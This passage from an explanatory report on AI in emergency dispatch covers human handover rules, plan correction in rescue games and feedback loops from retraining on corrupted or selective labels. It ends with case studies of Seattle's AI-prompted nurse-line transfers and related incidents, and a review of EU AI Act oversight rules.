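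Asking also takes time. At 40 words a minute, typing a 12-word question takes 18 seconds, and reading a 60-word answer takes about 16 more. That 34-second delay hardly matters to someone planning the next day's inspections, but during a cardiac arrest call it would be longer than the 20-second lead that the Copenhagen alert gave dispatchers. Speaking would be faster than typing, but the call taker is already speaking to the caller.

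### When the system asks

Call-taking software could point out what operators haven't thought to ask by comparing the conversation with the protocol, finding the unanswered questions and suggesting the one most likely to change the decision. Suppose a caller says that his wife has fainted and is "breathing funny". The software suggests asking whether her chest is rising regularly rather than how old she is, because her exact age probably won't change the response. The operator asks the question or skips it, and the software updates its advice.

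Language models can conduct this kind of questioning in simulations. In *DispatchMAS* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues had one language model play the dispatcher and another the caller in 100 invented calls based on 50 patient records. Four physicians who rated the transcripts judged that the software dispatcher had contacted the right responders in 94% of cases and given advice in 91%. It also gathered information faster at the start of life-threatening calls.

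A simulated caller doesn't drop the phone or run to another room, and no human dispatcher took part. Judging by the ratings, the model seems able to follow the steps of a call, but the study didn't test whether its suggestions would help a dispatcher listening to a real caller. Li and colleagues present the system mainly as a way to test protocols, which is a reasonable use.

An assistant's question can also get lost among other messages. In a pilot for *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, drone alerts appeared in one tab and the software's advice in another. Operators felt pressed to respond to the alerts and often missed important advice. The researchers then put both in one tab, in different colours. In a dispatch room, a suggested question might work better as the next line of the protocol, where the call taker is already looking.

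Hou and colleagues interviewed ambulance clinicians, who worried that AI would disrupt their workflow and reduce their professional autonomy. The interviews recorded opinions about possible tools and didn't test an assistant, but they suggest that staff should be able to skip a question from the system without having to justify it.

### When the software should hand over a case

Software that handles some cases by itself can also ask a person to take one over. It should do so when

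expected loss if the software decides > expected loss if a person decides + cost of the delay

Suppose that software sorts calls that don't sound urgent by putting them in a queue, sending an ambulance or passing them to a nurse for more questions. In this invented example, leaving a seriously ill patient in the queue counts as 100 points of harm, and sending a needless ambulance counts as 10. The nurse misses one in five serious cases and needlessly sends an ambulance to one in 20 of the other patients. Passing a call to the nurse also delays other callers, which adds 1.5 points on a quiet shift and 4 on a busy one.

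| Chance of serious illness | Software's better choice | Its expected loss | Loss with the nurse, quiet shift | Loss with the nurse, busy shift | Hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Queue | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.7 | No |
| 4% | Queue | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 | On a quiet shift |
| 10% | Send | 9.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 40% | Send | 6.0 | 9.8 | 12.3 | No |

At 4%, for example, the expected loss from the nurse's missed cases is 0.04 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.8 points, and the expected loss from needless ambulances is 0.96 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.48. Adding the 1.5 points for delay gives about 2.8, less than the 4 points expected if the software queues the call.

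On a quiet shift, the software should hand over calls to a nurse when the risk is between about 2.5% and 27%. On a busy shift, the range narrows to between about 6% and 19%. At a 40% risk, sending an ambulance immediately is better than asking a nurse, who might miss the illness.

The nurse's error rate has to be measured on the kind of call the software hands over. These calls are probably harder than average, because a clear description would have let the software decide. If the nurse missed half of the serious cases instead of one in five, handing over a call with a 4% risk on a quiet shift would bring almost no benefit.

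The rule also relies on the software's risk estimate. If the software estimates a 1% risk for patients whose true risk is 10%, it will queue them without involving an operator. A service would therefore need to check a random sample of the calls the software kept, as well as those it handed over.

Another option is to leave every decision with a person but give them more time when the AI's confidence is low. Rastogi and colleagues proposed this, according to Domfeh and Dancy. A dispatch centre could do this only if another call taker were free to answer the next call.

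### Correcting a plan while it is under way

An operator may know about a blocked road or an exhausted crew that is missing from a planning system's data. If the operator can enter that fact, the system can recompute the plan while the work continues. Researchers in the British ORCHID project studied this with AtomicOrchid, a game in which players with phones ran around a university campus, rescuing virtual targets from a virtual radioactive cloud. Each rescue needed two players with the right roles, such as a medic and a firefighter. Unlike the players, a coordinator at headquarters could see the whole cloud.

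*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, by Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, describes the version in which software sent tasks directly to the players, who could accept or reject them. If a medic rejected a target, the software added a constraint barring that medic from that target, then recomputed the plan. The correction took one tap and took effect during the task, whether or not anyone later used it to retrain the software.

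Players rejected 11 tasks, all of which would have split up a team or paired people who were far apart. The suggested partners were 86 metres apart on average for rejected tasks, compared with 12 metres for accepted ones. In nine of the 11 cases, a single rejection led to a task that suited the player's current team.

Teams rescued 12 and 11 targets in the two sessions with the planner and eight in the one session without it. Players with the planner also ended the game in better simulated health. But with only three sessions, one unusually good or bad team could explain much of the difference. Most of the 24 participants were students, and members of the research team ran headquarters.

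Rejecting a task could help one pair of players but disrupt other teams, because the software could change their tasks too, and they didn't know why. Recomputing the plan also takes time, and the new plan may be no more acceptable than the old one. Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues therefore designed a planner that considers possible rejections in advance, described in *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*. This is computationally demanding, because eight players who can each accept or reject a task could respond in 256 combinations.

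### Who should make the correction

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of correcting the plan. In one, the software sent tasks straight to the players, and headquarters could intervene only by text message. In the other, headquarters approved or edited each task first and could ask the software to replan around any task headquarters wanted to keep. The figures for the direct version match those Ramchurn's team reported for the two planner sessions, so they almost certainly come from the same games.

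| | Sent directly to players | Approved by headquarters first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks accepted | 24 of 51 (47%) | 30 of 39 (77%) |
| Tasks completed | 21 of 51 (41%) | 28 of 39 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

Acceptance and completion improved, but teams didn't rescue a larger share of the targets. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the approval step, because it counts only the 39 tasks that headquarters didn't discard. Of all 50 tasks that the software and headquarters drew up, players accepted 60% and completed 56%. The researchers had also improved the players' map, which may explain some of the gains. The approval step probably kept some confusing instructions from reaching players without making the overall rescue more successful.

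In one exchange, two players were already on their way to a target, but they hadn't both pressed "accept", so the software proposed a different one. The coordinator ticked a box marked "keep" beside their current task and asked for a new plan, which arrived seven seconds later and kept the two players on their original target. The coordinator could make this correction without explaining the situation in words or rebuilding the rest of the plan.

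Another correction went badly. A coordinator called the software's first plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the radioactive cloud. Headquarters had to cancel two of the tasks, two players "died", and the team rescued only one of the three new targets. In an earlier session, though, a coordinator sent players to a target that the software had ruled out as too dangerous, and they saved it because they ran faster than the software had assumed.

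The same approach can be used to direct drones. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues had 40 people in a laboratory assign search tasks to drones, some by hand and some together with software, sometimes when drones could drop out. *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, by Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, presents HAC-ER, a larger system that combines public reports, drone searches and task planning for rescue teams. HAC-ER also tracks where each piece of information came from. If a report turned out to be false, this record could help a coordinator find the plans that relied on it. Experts and volunteers helped design HAC-ER and test it in laboratory studies and field trials, but not in real disasters.

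In more recent work, the software does more to manage changes. Domfeh and Dancy describe a system by Al-hussaini that reassigns tasks among several robots when information reaches the supervisor late or incomplete. A language model could make corrections easier to enter by letting a commander say "the bridge is closed to trucks" instead of finding the right box to tick, but it might record the bridge as closed to all traffic. The commander should see the recorded constraint and the routes it would change before any crew receives new orders.

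Software can also prompt an operator to check a correction. AtomicOrchid's interface prevented headquarters from sending a pair with the wrong roles, but not from sending players towards the cloud. The planning software had a forecast of the cloud's path, so the interface could have shown it and asked the coordinator to confirm the order. A coordinator who knew that the players could outrun the cloud would have lost a few seconds, and one who had overlooked the danger could have reconsidered.

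## What happens to an operator's correction after the decision

AtomicOrchid's players could change the plan on the screen within seconds. Changing the software takes longer because other people have to record the operator's correction, find out what happened to the patient, turn the case into training data and test the retrained model. Someone also has to tell the operator the outcome, or the operator can't learn from it.

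### From an override to a new model

If software proposes a low priority for a breathless caller and the call taker raises it, a log that keeps only the final priority doesn't record the disagreement. The Swedish trial's server also stored the software's scores, so Spangler and colleagues could count overrides afterwards, though they couldn't see the reasons. Some disagreements never lead to an override. The Oslo dispatchers whom Jamtli and colleagues interviewed considered their protocol mandatory and sent ambulances they thought unnecessary, so a log would record them as agreeing with it.

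Finding the outcome is hard even for a research team. In the Swedish trial, ambulance records lacked 11% to 14% of the values for each vital sign. The researchers used hospital records to reduce these gaps to under 5%. At the second centre, technical problems kept them from gathering full hospital outcomes, and they left that centre out of one analysis.

Developers then have to decide what to use as the label, or right answer, for each case. If they use the final priority, every override is treated as correct, even when the call taker was wrong. If they use the patient's outcome, as in the Swedish tool, an override has no direct effect on training.

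A retrained model can also be worse than the old one. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that updates to clinical models can introduce new risks. Hospitals often test a model in a "silent trial", where clinicians don't see its predictions. But Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that because nobody acts on the predictions, a silent trial can't show how they will distort later training data.

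### Labels that copy the software

Suppose software classifies a confused caller as drunk when he is having a stroke, and a busy call taker accepts the category. If developers train the next version on accepted categories, the mistake enters the training data as a correct answer. Over-reliance on the software can then harm future callers as well as this one.

Adam and colleagues use the term error amplification for a model's mistakes affecting the outcomes on which it is later retrained. They simulated this with about 31,000 records from an intensive care unit in Boston, using a model that predicted death within 48 hours. In their scenario, the model wrongly marks a patient as dying, clinicians switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, which makes the prediction look right. They trained the model on three years of data and retrained it every year for two decades, assuming the worst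 case, in which every false alarm became a recorded death.

The model got worse at predicting real deaths, but it could appear stable or even improved when judged by the corrupted records. The damage depended heavily on the alert threshold. The threshold that initially best balanced missed deaths and false alarms had a false-alarm rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, performed slightly worse at first but better in later years. When false alarms were common, large neural networks deteriorated faster than a simple statistical model because they could fit the false labels more closely.

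The researchers found that a model deteriorated less when simulated users rejected half of its false alarms than when a stricter threshold halved their number. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas the simulated users rejected errors at random, including those the model was most confident about. Real operators may help less if they mostly accept confident advice.

The problem is worse for rare emergencies because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If Copenhagen's dispatchers had accepted every cardiac arrest alert and developers had used those decisions as labels, more than four in five of the cases labelled as arrests would have been false alarms. Developers can avoid this by labelling only confirmed arrests as arrests.

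Retraining can also make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports this effect in experiments with images and language in which a model's outputs entered later training data.

### How weaker checking turns improvement into decline

A toy model shows how much depends on the operator. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a dispatch centre. Software finds a share *s* of emergencies, and operators catch a share *c* of the ones it misses. Every emergency that either of them finds gets a label. The retrained software then finds a share *r* of the labelled emergencies, so its new share is:

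s′ = r(s + (1 − s)c)

Suppose that *r* is 0.95 and the software starts by finding 80% of emergencies.

| Times retrained | Operators catch half of the misses | Operators catch a tenth of the misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 85.5% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 68.5% |
| Eventually | 90.5% | 65.5% |

The software learns equally well in both columns. Each retraining loses 5% of the labelled emergencies, which the operators' catches have to offset. In the first round, operators who catch half of the misses add 10 percentage points and retraining loses 4.5 points, while operators who catch a tenth add 2 points and retraining loses 4.1. To keep the software at 80%, operators would have to catch about 21% of its misses.

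A service might not notice the decline. In both columns, the software finds 95% of recorded emergencies at every retraining, because the records leave out the ones that everybody missed.

The model's assumption about unfamiliar emergencies is pessimistic, because real software might recognise some that resemble nothing in its labels. Keeping *c* constant is optimistic, though. If operators check less as the software improves, a service could move from the left-hand column to the right-hand one.

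### Outcomes seen only for cases someone acted on

A dispatch service learns a lot about patients who get an ambulance and often nothing about those who don't. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court.

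*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the consequence for a model. Developers want it to estimate how likely an emergency is, given what the caller said. If they train it only on calls that got an ambulance, it estimates that likelihood only for callers who a person thought needed one. A caller with vague dizziness may get an ambulance only when something in his voice worries the call taker. The model could then overestimate the risk for dizzy callers in general, while never learning from the heart attacks among those told to stay at home.

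Ordinary dispatch research has the same gap. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, from Sweden, included only calls in which an ambulance crew assessed the patient, so it could compare dispatchers' priorities with crews' findings but couldn't count emergencies among callers who got no ambulance.

*Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* examined emergency calls about suspected COVID-19 that were triaged without AI. Of 2,000 patients who got no ambulance, 70 died or needed organ support within 30 days. Among those who got an ambulance, 1,335 did, so the decision to send one had a sensitivity of 95%. If the researchers had followed only patients who got an ambulance, they would have missed the other 70 and calculated a sensitivity of 100%.

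Testing a new system has the same weakness as training one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data come from the decisions the system is meant to improve. A new model might correctly identify some of those 70 patients, but without follow-up, evaluators could not confirm that it was right.

Retraining can make selective labels more damaging because each version of the software affects which outcomes the next one learns from. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, combine this problem with "performative prediction", in which using a model changes the population it makes predictions about. For example, callers might learn that mentioning chest pain brings an ambulance sooner. Earlier work had shown that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model if the population doesn't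 react too strongly, but that result assumed that developers see every outcome.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail when they don't. In their example, the visible cases are an unrepresentative tenth of the total. Training on that tenth instead of all cases moves the model's single adjustable setting from one end of its allowed range to the other, even though the population never changes.

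Their remedy is to keep the unseen cases in the training data and give each one a range of possible risks instead of a label. The model then trains against a pessimistic estimate within that range. The possible error after one retraining grows with the share of unseen cases and the width of their ranges. In simulated lending, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. A dispatch service could narrow the ranges by following up some callers. In the COVID-19 study, the estimated average risk for patients who got no ambulance was between 2.8% and 4.4%, but some groups of callers may have had a much higher risk.

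### When a correct alert looks false

Successful treatment can also distort the records. Suppose software warns that a breathless caller will deteriorate. An ambulance arrives early, the crew gives oxygen, and the patient recovers without being admitted to hospital. If the label is hospital admission, the alert counts as a false alarm. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes such intervention effects from selective labels. Here the service does see an outcome, but not the one that would have followed without the alert.

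Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how far this can mislead a hospital. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured positive predictive value fell about 65% below its true value, although the model hadn't changed. The hospital might retrain or abandon the tool because its alerts had led to successful treatment.

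They propose correcting the figure by estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented:

true predictive value = observed value + (share of all patients saved from the outcome ÷ share of all patients with an alert)

Suppose that software raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Twenty of the 100 deteriorate, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents another 30 from doing so. The observed positive predictive value is 20%, but the true value is 50%, because 50 of the 100 would have deteriorated without that treatment. The number of prevented cases is hard to determine because researchers have to estimate the treatment's effect from other patients, and they can't fully test whether those patients were comparable.

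The effect was smaller in a hospital that uses such a tool. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and surveyed clinicians, who disagreed with 34 of the alerts. In the simulated scenario closest to the hospital's experience, 10% of alerts prevented the outcome. Each retraining in that scenario took less than 2% off the model's score for ranking patients by risk, but the losses added up.

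*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that if developers keep retraining on such records, the model can lose the signals that made it useful. The model might learn that breathless callers usually recover and lower their priority. Ambulances would then reach them later, and more of these callers would deteriorate.

Developers can leave suspect cases out of the training data, but they need to know whether correct alarms were recorded as false or false alarms as correct. Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate might help, because some of them stayed well as a result of the alert. But this also removes ordinary false alarms, which the model needs to learn from. Adam and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which false alarms were recorded as deaths. In their simulation, removing every new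 case that the model had flagged worked best of the remedies they compared. Methods that tried to identify individual false labels did poorly, and no better than chance on one of the datasets.

### Software that learns from people's labels

AIDR, the tweet-sorting platform, is an early example of a system that collects labels directly from people. Domfeh and Dancy describe its repeated rounds of labelling as active learning, which usually saves effort by having volunteers label the messages that are hardest for the model to classify. A label for "we need water on the second floor" would improve the model little if it already recognises requests for help, but one for "still no water here" might improve it a lot.

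Volunteers can read the whole tweet and usually don't have to wait for an outcome, so these labels are easier to obtain than the truth about an emergency call. But Domfeh and Dancy warn that AIDR depends on a continuous supply of volunteers, who get tired of labelling. The score of 0.80 from the Pakistan earthquake doesn't show how much each label contributed. Measuring that requires scores before and after each batch:

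gain per label = (new score − old score) ÷ number of new labels

If 400 new labels raised a score from 0.76 to 0.80, the gain would be 0.01 per 100 labels. The next 400 might add much less, and a coordinator could then give the volunteers other work. The test messages should be a random sample, because choosing difficult ones would make the model look worse than it is.

A newer approach uses experts' decisions as labels only where experts would be likely to agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations inspired by a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are visible only if a worker decides to investigate. The method learns from workers' decisions on clear cases and from observed outcomes on the others. It performed best in every simulated case except the one where the researchers expected it to fail. For emergency calls,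 it could supply labels for callers who clearly didn't need an ambulance. But experts can agree because they share a bias or have all been following the same software, so the decisions should come from people who haven't seen its advice.

The Swedish dispatch tool shows that a system in live use can improve without learning from overrides. Spangler and colleagues retrained it twice on newer outcomes, once after monitoring suggested that its predictions might be getting worse. The tool's own rankings probably biased those data very little, because only 4,207 of 51,782 potentially eligible patients were in a comparison, and about half of the comparisons hid the software's choice.

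### What operators learn from the software

Operators can absorb a system's errors too. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

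New participants then judged 300 groups of faces, giving their own answer before seeing the network's. Before this task, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During it, the rate averaged 56.3% and reached 61.4% by the last block. Because they answered first, they had learned the network's bias rather than copied its answer to each group.

People who saw other people's answers didn't become more biased, partly because those answers were less biased than the network's and partly because of how participants viewed AI. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, or people's answers as an AI's, participants became more biased, but less than when the network's answers were presented as an AI's.

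The network exaggerated a small human bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a bias of three percentage points, its answers had the same bias, but when they trained it on random labels with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Emergency records are noisy too, so if call takers slightly underrate certain callers, software trained on those records could underrate them more and pass the stronger bias on to new staff.

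Learning from AI can also be useful. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large relative to their starting performance.

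Making brief judgements of faces and dots is very different from handling an emergency call, and an experienced nurse would probably be harder to influence. But participants had only the AI's answers to learn from, much like call takers who get no feedback.

Operators may also lose skill if they stop forming their own judgement. In the toy model, this would lower *c*, the share of misses they catch, and so make the software worse. The Swedish trial found no sign that dispatchers' choices without the ranking got better or worse over time. This is weak evidence against skill loss, because staff made only about 40 comparisons a month and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial decline. A clearer answer would come from testing the same staff on recorded calls, without software, before a tool arrives and every year afterwards.

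### Keeping the evidence independent

The best protection is an outcome that doesn't depend on the software or on whether the operator accepts its advice. Spangler and colleagues judged dispatchers' choices by the vital signs that crews measured on arrival, which weren't among the outcomes used to train the model. This measure isn't fully independent, because a patient can get worse while waiting for an ambulance.

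Hospital and death records can reveal emergencies that both the operator and the software missed. In the toy model, if operators catch only a tenth of the software's misses but these records reveal 40% of the rest, the software settles at about 90% instead of 65.5%. A service can also search its own records for warning signs. Packendorff, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) developed such a method for ambulance records in *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, because staff reports can miss harmful events. For a dispatch centre, a useful sign might be a second call about the same patient within a day.

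Blind samples show what people would decide without the software. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. In a dispatch centre, a second call taker could instead listen to recordings without seeing the software's output, and this wouldn't delay anyone. Reviewing 1% of Copenhagen's 130,000 annual calls would take about 108 hours at five minutes a call. But those 1,300 calls would include only about nine cardiac arrests, and the software would miss one or two of them. Blind samples therefore suit common decisions, such as call categories, better than rare emergencies.

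Hiding the advice in some cases, as both dispatch trials did, shows what happens without it. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once the tool has become part of normal care. The harm can be small. If the Swedish service hid one ranking in 20, it would make about three fewer correct choices per 1,000 comparisons, judging by the trial's results. But at 40 comparisons a month, it would hide only two, so it would need years to detect a change. Hiding advice is harder to justify for a cardiac arrest alert that demonstrably saves lives than for a tool whose benefit is still in doubt.

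Reason codes could make overrides more useful. A dispatcher who rejects the recommended ambulance could tap "road closed", "wrong location" or "patient sounds worse". A closed road calls for better map data. Only "patient sounds worse" bears on the medical prediction, because it suggests that the software missed something in the call and that someone should check the outcome. Choosing from a short list with an "other" option would take a second or two, though a busy dispatcher may tap the first reason. The log should also record whether the operator saw the advice, so that developers can tell which decisions it could have influenced.

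A service should check the outcomes of a random sample of accepted advice as well as overrides, because operators sometimes accept wrong advice and the software's mistakes then become training labels. It should send both sets of results to the call takers who handled those calls. A call taker could draw the wrong lesson from one surprising outcome, so the service could group results in a monthly summary. The summary might show that a call taker overrode 20 low-priority recommendations and that 12 of those patients needed urgent care, with links to the recordings. The call taker could then listen for what distinguished those 12 calls from the other eight.

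## Who is responsible for checking the AI: laws, agencies and incidents

Following up on outcomes takes staff time and can embarrass the service, so it may not happen unless someone is required to do it. In Seattle, dispatchers decided whether to act on each AI prompt, but the fire department didn't track what happened to callers after dispatchers transferred them.

### Seattle from 2019 to 2026

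In 2019 the Seattle Fire Department agreed to share emergency calls with Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert, to train the company's software. At first the department used the AI only to review completed calls, for example to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions, according to the Seattle Times investigation *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

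That year a technology officer in the city government warned the department that using AI on medical calls would pose equity risks. She knew of research on racial and gender bias in AI. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo also covered disabilities and accents. Accents are a concern for software that works from speech. Her recommendations, which included a plan to share details with the public, "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026).

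In February 2022 Seattle opened a nurse line for callers with minor problems. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to be able to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, runs the line from a call centre in Texas. Its nurses can direct a caller to a clinic or a video appointment, or order an ambulance. According to EMS1, the city exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its waiting-time standards and from tracking.

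In December 2023, the AI began advising dispatchers during live calls. It listens to every medical call, and when it classifies one as suitable for the nurse line, the dispatcher sees a pop-up suggesting the transfer. The dispatcher can ignore it, and assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that nobody is penalised for doing so.

Most residents had no way of knowing this until The Seattle Times published its investigation in June 2026. The Seattle Fire Department had confirmed the facts in late May, two months after the newspaper began asking. Corti had already publicised the use, and the department's *2023 annual report* mentioned an "AI component" that would route calls more quickly. But the report gave no indication that software was listening to callers and suggesting which of them should speak to a nurse before getting an ambulance.

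Seattle already had a procedure that might have exposed the system earlier. A city ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that the AI went into use without this review. The department's ordinary dispatch software, which recommends what type of unit to send, had been through the process, and *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022) examined it for the City Auditor.

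The city council questioned the department in September 2026. In November, after The Seattle Times reported on the 2019 memo, experts urged the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation was complete.

### How often dispatchers followed the prompts

The department has given no figure for how often dispatchers followed the prompts. The closest measure is the number of calls sent to the nurse line. In a 2024 Corti press release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in those calls. The department told Beekman in May 2026 that the true increase was 32%.

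An increase in transfers can't show how dispatchers treated the advice. Suppose they transferred 8,000 calls a year before the prompts and 10,560 afterwards, a rise of 32%, and the prompts caused all 2,560 extra transfers. If the software suggested transferring 3,200 calls that dispatchers would otherwise have kept, they followed 80% of those suggestions, but if it suggested transferring 25,600 such calls, they followed 10%. The 80% rate might be a sign of over-reliance and the 10% rate a sign of alert fatigue, but the number of transfers would be the same. Neither rate would show how many of the transfers were right.

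Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others, but he told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened. Dispatchers may have differed in how they treated the prompts, or the prompts may have raised everyone's rate by a similar amount. Sayre still said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. That seems premature, because more transfers are an improvement only if the callers were suitable for the nurse line, and Lombard said that the department had no figures to share on whether the AI had improved outcomes.

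### What the fire chief said about tracking

Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the council that dispatchers, not the AI, make the final decision. He also acknowledged that the department stops tracking these calls, apparently once the nurse line has taken over, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that he considered it the contractor's job to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances. The department may still be able to calculate how often dispatchers followed the AI's prompts, since he didn't say that it keeps no record of them.

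The missing information matters because the nurse is the second human check. A nurse who realises that a transferred caller is seriously ill can order an ambulance, but it has no deadline to arrive. The patient may therefore wait hours even after the nurse catches the mistake, and a department that doesn't follow the call wouldn't find out.

None of the reports identifies a caller harmed by an AI prompt. In one widely reported case, Pamela Hogan, a retiree, called 911 in 2022, was sent to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She was later found dead at home, and her estate is suing. EMS1 notes that it isn't clear the wait killed her, and the live prompts can't have played a part because they began only in December 2023. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, nevertheless links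 the software to delayed responses and a wrongful death lawsuit. Still, the absence of known harm isn't evidence of safety, because the department knows so little about transferred callers.

### The replies, and a stricter process for taking notes

The department told Beekman that it had taken a conservative approach and that dispatchers have "ultimate authority". Scoggins told the council that the department had adopted the tool to cope with a rapidly growing number of calls. Corti said that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols and that the increase in transfers was consistent with them. It also said that it can't use Seattle's data to train models for other customers.

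These replies answer the charge that a machine was deciding who got an ambulance, but not the complaint about evidence. Councilmember Rob Saka said that humans must remain in the loop "end to end". Seattle already had a human in the loop when the dispatcher made the transfer, but nobody in the department was looking at the results.

Lombard promised more openness, and the city followed a stricter process for its next Corti product. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a six-month pilot of software that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the software and switch it off if a patient objects. A crew member takes handwritten notes, uses them to correct the transcript, checks the medical details that a language model extracts, and copies those details into the patient's record.

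The handwritten notes are a good safeguard because they don't depend on the software. But when asked for metrics on the assessment form, the department named none and wrote only that it would work with Corti on any analysis, so the pilot could end without anyone knowing how many errors the crews caught or missed.

On the assumptions above, suspending the 911 prompts, as the experts want, would also leave dispatchers with about seven more calls a day that they now transfer, and some of those would tie up an ambulance. A compromise would be to hide the prompts on a random half of calls, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts, and follow every caller who triggers one, whether or not the dispatcher sees it. The University of Washington is already evaluating the system, and this comparison would give it much stronger evidence than the rise in transfers.

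### Where two other systems lost the human

New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no call taker is free, so these callers reach software before a person. This could be reasonable, because the calls would otherwise go unanswered and later callers about the same crash rarely have anything to add. But a caller who seems to be reporting a known crash may have seen a second one, or may know that a passenger has stopped breathing. To check the system, the city would need to review a sample of calls that the software treated as duplicates and count how many contained new information.

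In Baltimore County, Maryland, staff correctly checked an AI alert, but police still acted on it. On 20 October 2025, software that scans school camera footage for guns flagged a student at Kenwood High School who had been holding a bag of crisps. According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after finding no weapon. The principal, who reportedly hadn't realised it was cancelled, told the school's police officer about the alert, and the officer called for support. Police handcuffed and searched the student.

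Omnilert, which makes the software, said the process had worked as intended. That is fair if the process ends when a reviewer cancels the alert. But the original alert had already reached someone who could call the police, and the cancellation didn't stop her from acting on it.

| | Seattle | New Orleans | Baltimore County |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Suggests sending a caller to a nurse | Screens some duplicate crash calls | Flags possible guns on camera |
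| Where a person checks it | Before the transfer | Nobody, at that moment | After the alert |
| Where oversight fails or could fail | The department stops following the caller | A caller with new information may not reach a person | The cancellation didn't stop the police response |

Requiring a human in the loop would change only the New Orleans system. Seattle would instead need someone to follow the transferred callers. Baltimore County would need either to hold back each alert until a reviewer confirmed it, or to send any cancellation to everyone who received the alert and require them to acknowledge it. Holding back alerts would delay the response to a real gun, so the choice depends on how quickly reviewers work.

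### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act lists software as high-risk if it evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets dispatch priorities or triages emergency patients. A tool like Seattle's would very probably qualify. Transcription software might not, because the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, even though a wrong transcript can do harm.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the services that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to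 make decisions about them. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on people's rights before first using such a system. Under these rules, Seattle's department would have had to make that assessment in 2023 and find a way to inform callers.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about it didn't reduce their omission errors. Six months of logs is also too short to show the kind of slow fall in compliance that may have occurred in the Swedish trial. Article 15 is stricter about feedback loops. If a system keeps learning while in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs.

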